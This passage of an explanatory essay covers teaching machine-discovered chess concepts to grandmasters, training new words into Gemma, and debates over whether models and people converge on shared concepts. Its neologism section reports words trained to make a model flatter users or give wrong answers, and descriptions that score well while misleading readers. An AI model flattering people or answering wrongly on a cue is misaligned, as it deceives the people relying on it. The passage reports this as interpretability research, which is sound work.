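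The second filter, for novelty, removed 27.1% of what remained. The researchers rebuilt each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games, and kept it if the AlphaZero version was always more accurate. Of 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would pass both filters. "Novel" here means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so a person may already have had the idea. The comparison favors AlphaZero's games somewhat, because the vectors came from them.

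### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions without any name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
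|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the Black king's defenses, so that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without that advance, White would be losing. A second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what the two puzzles have in common isn't obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward,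 so a person may be able to start using a category that nobody can yet describe.

The statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, got worse on 2 and stayed level on 3. These changes are whole numbers that add up to 11 puzzles, so the standard error can't be below about 0.3, and the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

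The study had no comparison group, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster might improve just by looking harder for surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as some of the student networks did. If that group had improved just as much, the particular concepts would not explain the gain.

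*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compared all-human groups with groups that had machine players in their first generation. Each generation learned from the one before. The groups that started with machine players earned more in every later generation. Their estimated advantage was about 405 units of reward among people who learned directly from machines, and 229 three generations later. People can therefore learn a machine's discovery and pass it on, at least when the discovery is a way of doing a task. The experiment does not show whether they can also learn a new way of sorting things.

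### The case for new words

Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of language by teaching with puzzles. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models will usually need new words, or neologisms, because the two form different concepts even where they seem to share one. For example, researchers called one neuron in a language model the "sentiment neuron" because it tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

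A good word is also general enough to come up often and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be used, while "thing" applies to almost everything and so conveys little. Words can also be combined, so someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat". This would be much harder if every mention of a house required a paragraph of explanation.

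Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary words, but say the description could be long and awkward to use. This makes their argument weaker than their title. If a description is always possible, people could understand a model with their existing vocabulary, only less conveniently. A new word also doesn't provide understanding by itself, since people can refer to a concept without knowing what belongs to it. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and add that a useful new concept must be close enough to what people already know for them to learn it.

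### Training a word into a frozen model

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. The new word starts with the vector of a neutral word, such as "single". Each training prompt is an ordinary question followed by "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new word. Each prompt comes with one answer that shows the concept being taught and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new word's vector, to make the first answer more likely both in itself and relative to the second. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before when the new word isn't in the prompt.

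The researchers then ask the model what the word means. They request synonyms, or put twelve open questions to it and have a larger model condense the replies into one instruction. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measure

share of gap closed = (result − normal behavior) / (training examples − normal behavior)

For short answers, the model normally writes 787 words and the training examples average 90, so a 90-word answer would score 100%. The new word scored 105%, or about 55 words.

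| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

It's remarkable that Gemma's descriptions worked at all, since it had never seen a definition of these words. But a description can score high without being right. For the word that stands for wrong answers, Gemma recommended a single random word, a string of characters or a confused tone. Following that description produces wrong answers more reliably than using the new word does, but a person who read it wouldn't learn that the concept was simply incorrectness. Hewitt writes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work,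 that it is still unknown under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

In an early trial, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. The researchers first took this for a mistake, but asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on models but makes little sense to people.

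A new word may add little for concepts that people can already describe. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) tested two new words on another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, a plain English instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the new word closed 95.5%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. When asked about the second word, the model sometimes invented others, such as "poornessily". The researchers suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word, which never appeared in the answers used for training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the vector for producing the word as well as the one for reading it, and uses more varied questions.

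Cases in which a model supplies the concept are more relevant. In their first paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between the best- and worst-rated ones. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 to answers that were "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 to those that were "extremely not" good. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and it did often rate refusals lowest. In the later paper, another word stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, but only 28% of the time when it saw five examples instead.

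These words let people refer to a model's preferences, but the experiments tested how models respond to them, not whether people can learn the categories. A person would still have to study examples, as the grandmasters did. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that the model teach its user by tracking what the user knows and adapting its explanations in conversation.

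### Would capable learners find the same categories?

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, very different learners will arrive at certain shared concepts because of how the world is structured. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this for two learners that make the same predictions but may use different internal variables.

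Suppose that either of two photographs of an animal is enough to identify its species, A. Another learner uses a variable B that accounts for everything the photographs have in common, so the photographs are independent of each other once B is fixed. Because either photograph alone determines A, A must then be independent of itself, which is possible only if it can't vary. B therefore determines the species, even if that learner was never taught about species. The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met.

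The guarantee covers only concepts that leave enough evidence in several separate places. It also requires both learners to already make the same predictions, which AlphaZero and a grandmaster do not. Learners with different aims may also need different concepts. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) argues that whether an abstraction is good depends on the questions one wants to answer with it. A frictionless plane is a fine abstraction for working out how a ball rolls, but useless for studying friction. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar about chess, where AlphaZero looks for the best move while people also exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time.

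Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what models converge to.

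Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Some common measures compare the similarities among all items at once, and these give unrelated representations a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so larger models have more chances to match by luck.

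To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one model's vector for a dog might be compared with the other's vector for a teapot, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled versions. The convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared. Models still agreed about which items are each other's nearest neighbors, but not about the distances between them. For example, two models might agree that a wolf is among the items closest to a dog but disagree about how close it is. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

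The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over many layers can remove a trend in overall similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in the information they use as well as in scale. Neighbor measures compare which items are related, while many of the others compare distances. This difference accounts for part of the contrast between local and global agreement.

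Similarity may also come from the design of the networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were less alike after training (a similarity score of 0.612) than before it (0.864). Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates this score, so the exact values may be unreliable. But the result means that high similarity between two trained models is poor evidence that they learned the same thing unless untrained models score lower.

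Models can also agree with each other but not with people, as Gemma and Gemini do about "lack". When language models share human categories, they may have copied them. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that these models learn the simplified picture of the world that people put into text, rather than the world itself. On that view, the match with WordNet is little evidence that WordNet's categories are natural.

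### What each view predicts

None of these proposals is specifically about taxonomies, so the predictions below are inferences from them.

| View | Most general categories | Fine distinctions | Where models exceed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | shared if many separate observations reveal them | shared on the same condition | no guarantee, because people and models predict differently |
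| Platonic hypothesis | increasingly shared as models improve | increasingly shared, including distances | the strongest models agree with each other, and less with people |
| Aristotelian hypothesis | may differ | shared as to which items are most alike | models agree about similar cases, but not about the overall arrangement |
| Hewitt and colleagues | may differ even under the same name | may differ even under the same name | the gap widens |

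The image models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested fit the Aristotelian row best, because they matched people well on category boundaries but much less well on broad relations. People also disagree with one another most about broad relations, so a mismatch there doesn't necessarily mean that a model's concepts are alien.

AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so it offers a cleaner test of whether models and people develop the same chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that it developed many human concepts, which is some of the best evidence for convergence. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against convergence in a different chess network. Human concepts such as control of the center could be detected with up to 85% accuracy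 in the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may still contain the concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

Both results are compatible with a model that learns the human concepts first and then builds less familiar ones from them. The grandmasters' gains suggest that people can learn some of these less familiar concepts, but the study can't show how many. The first filter removed meaningless vectors, but it also removed any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. So the grandmasters never saw any useful categories AlphaZero may have that no set of puzzles could teach.
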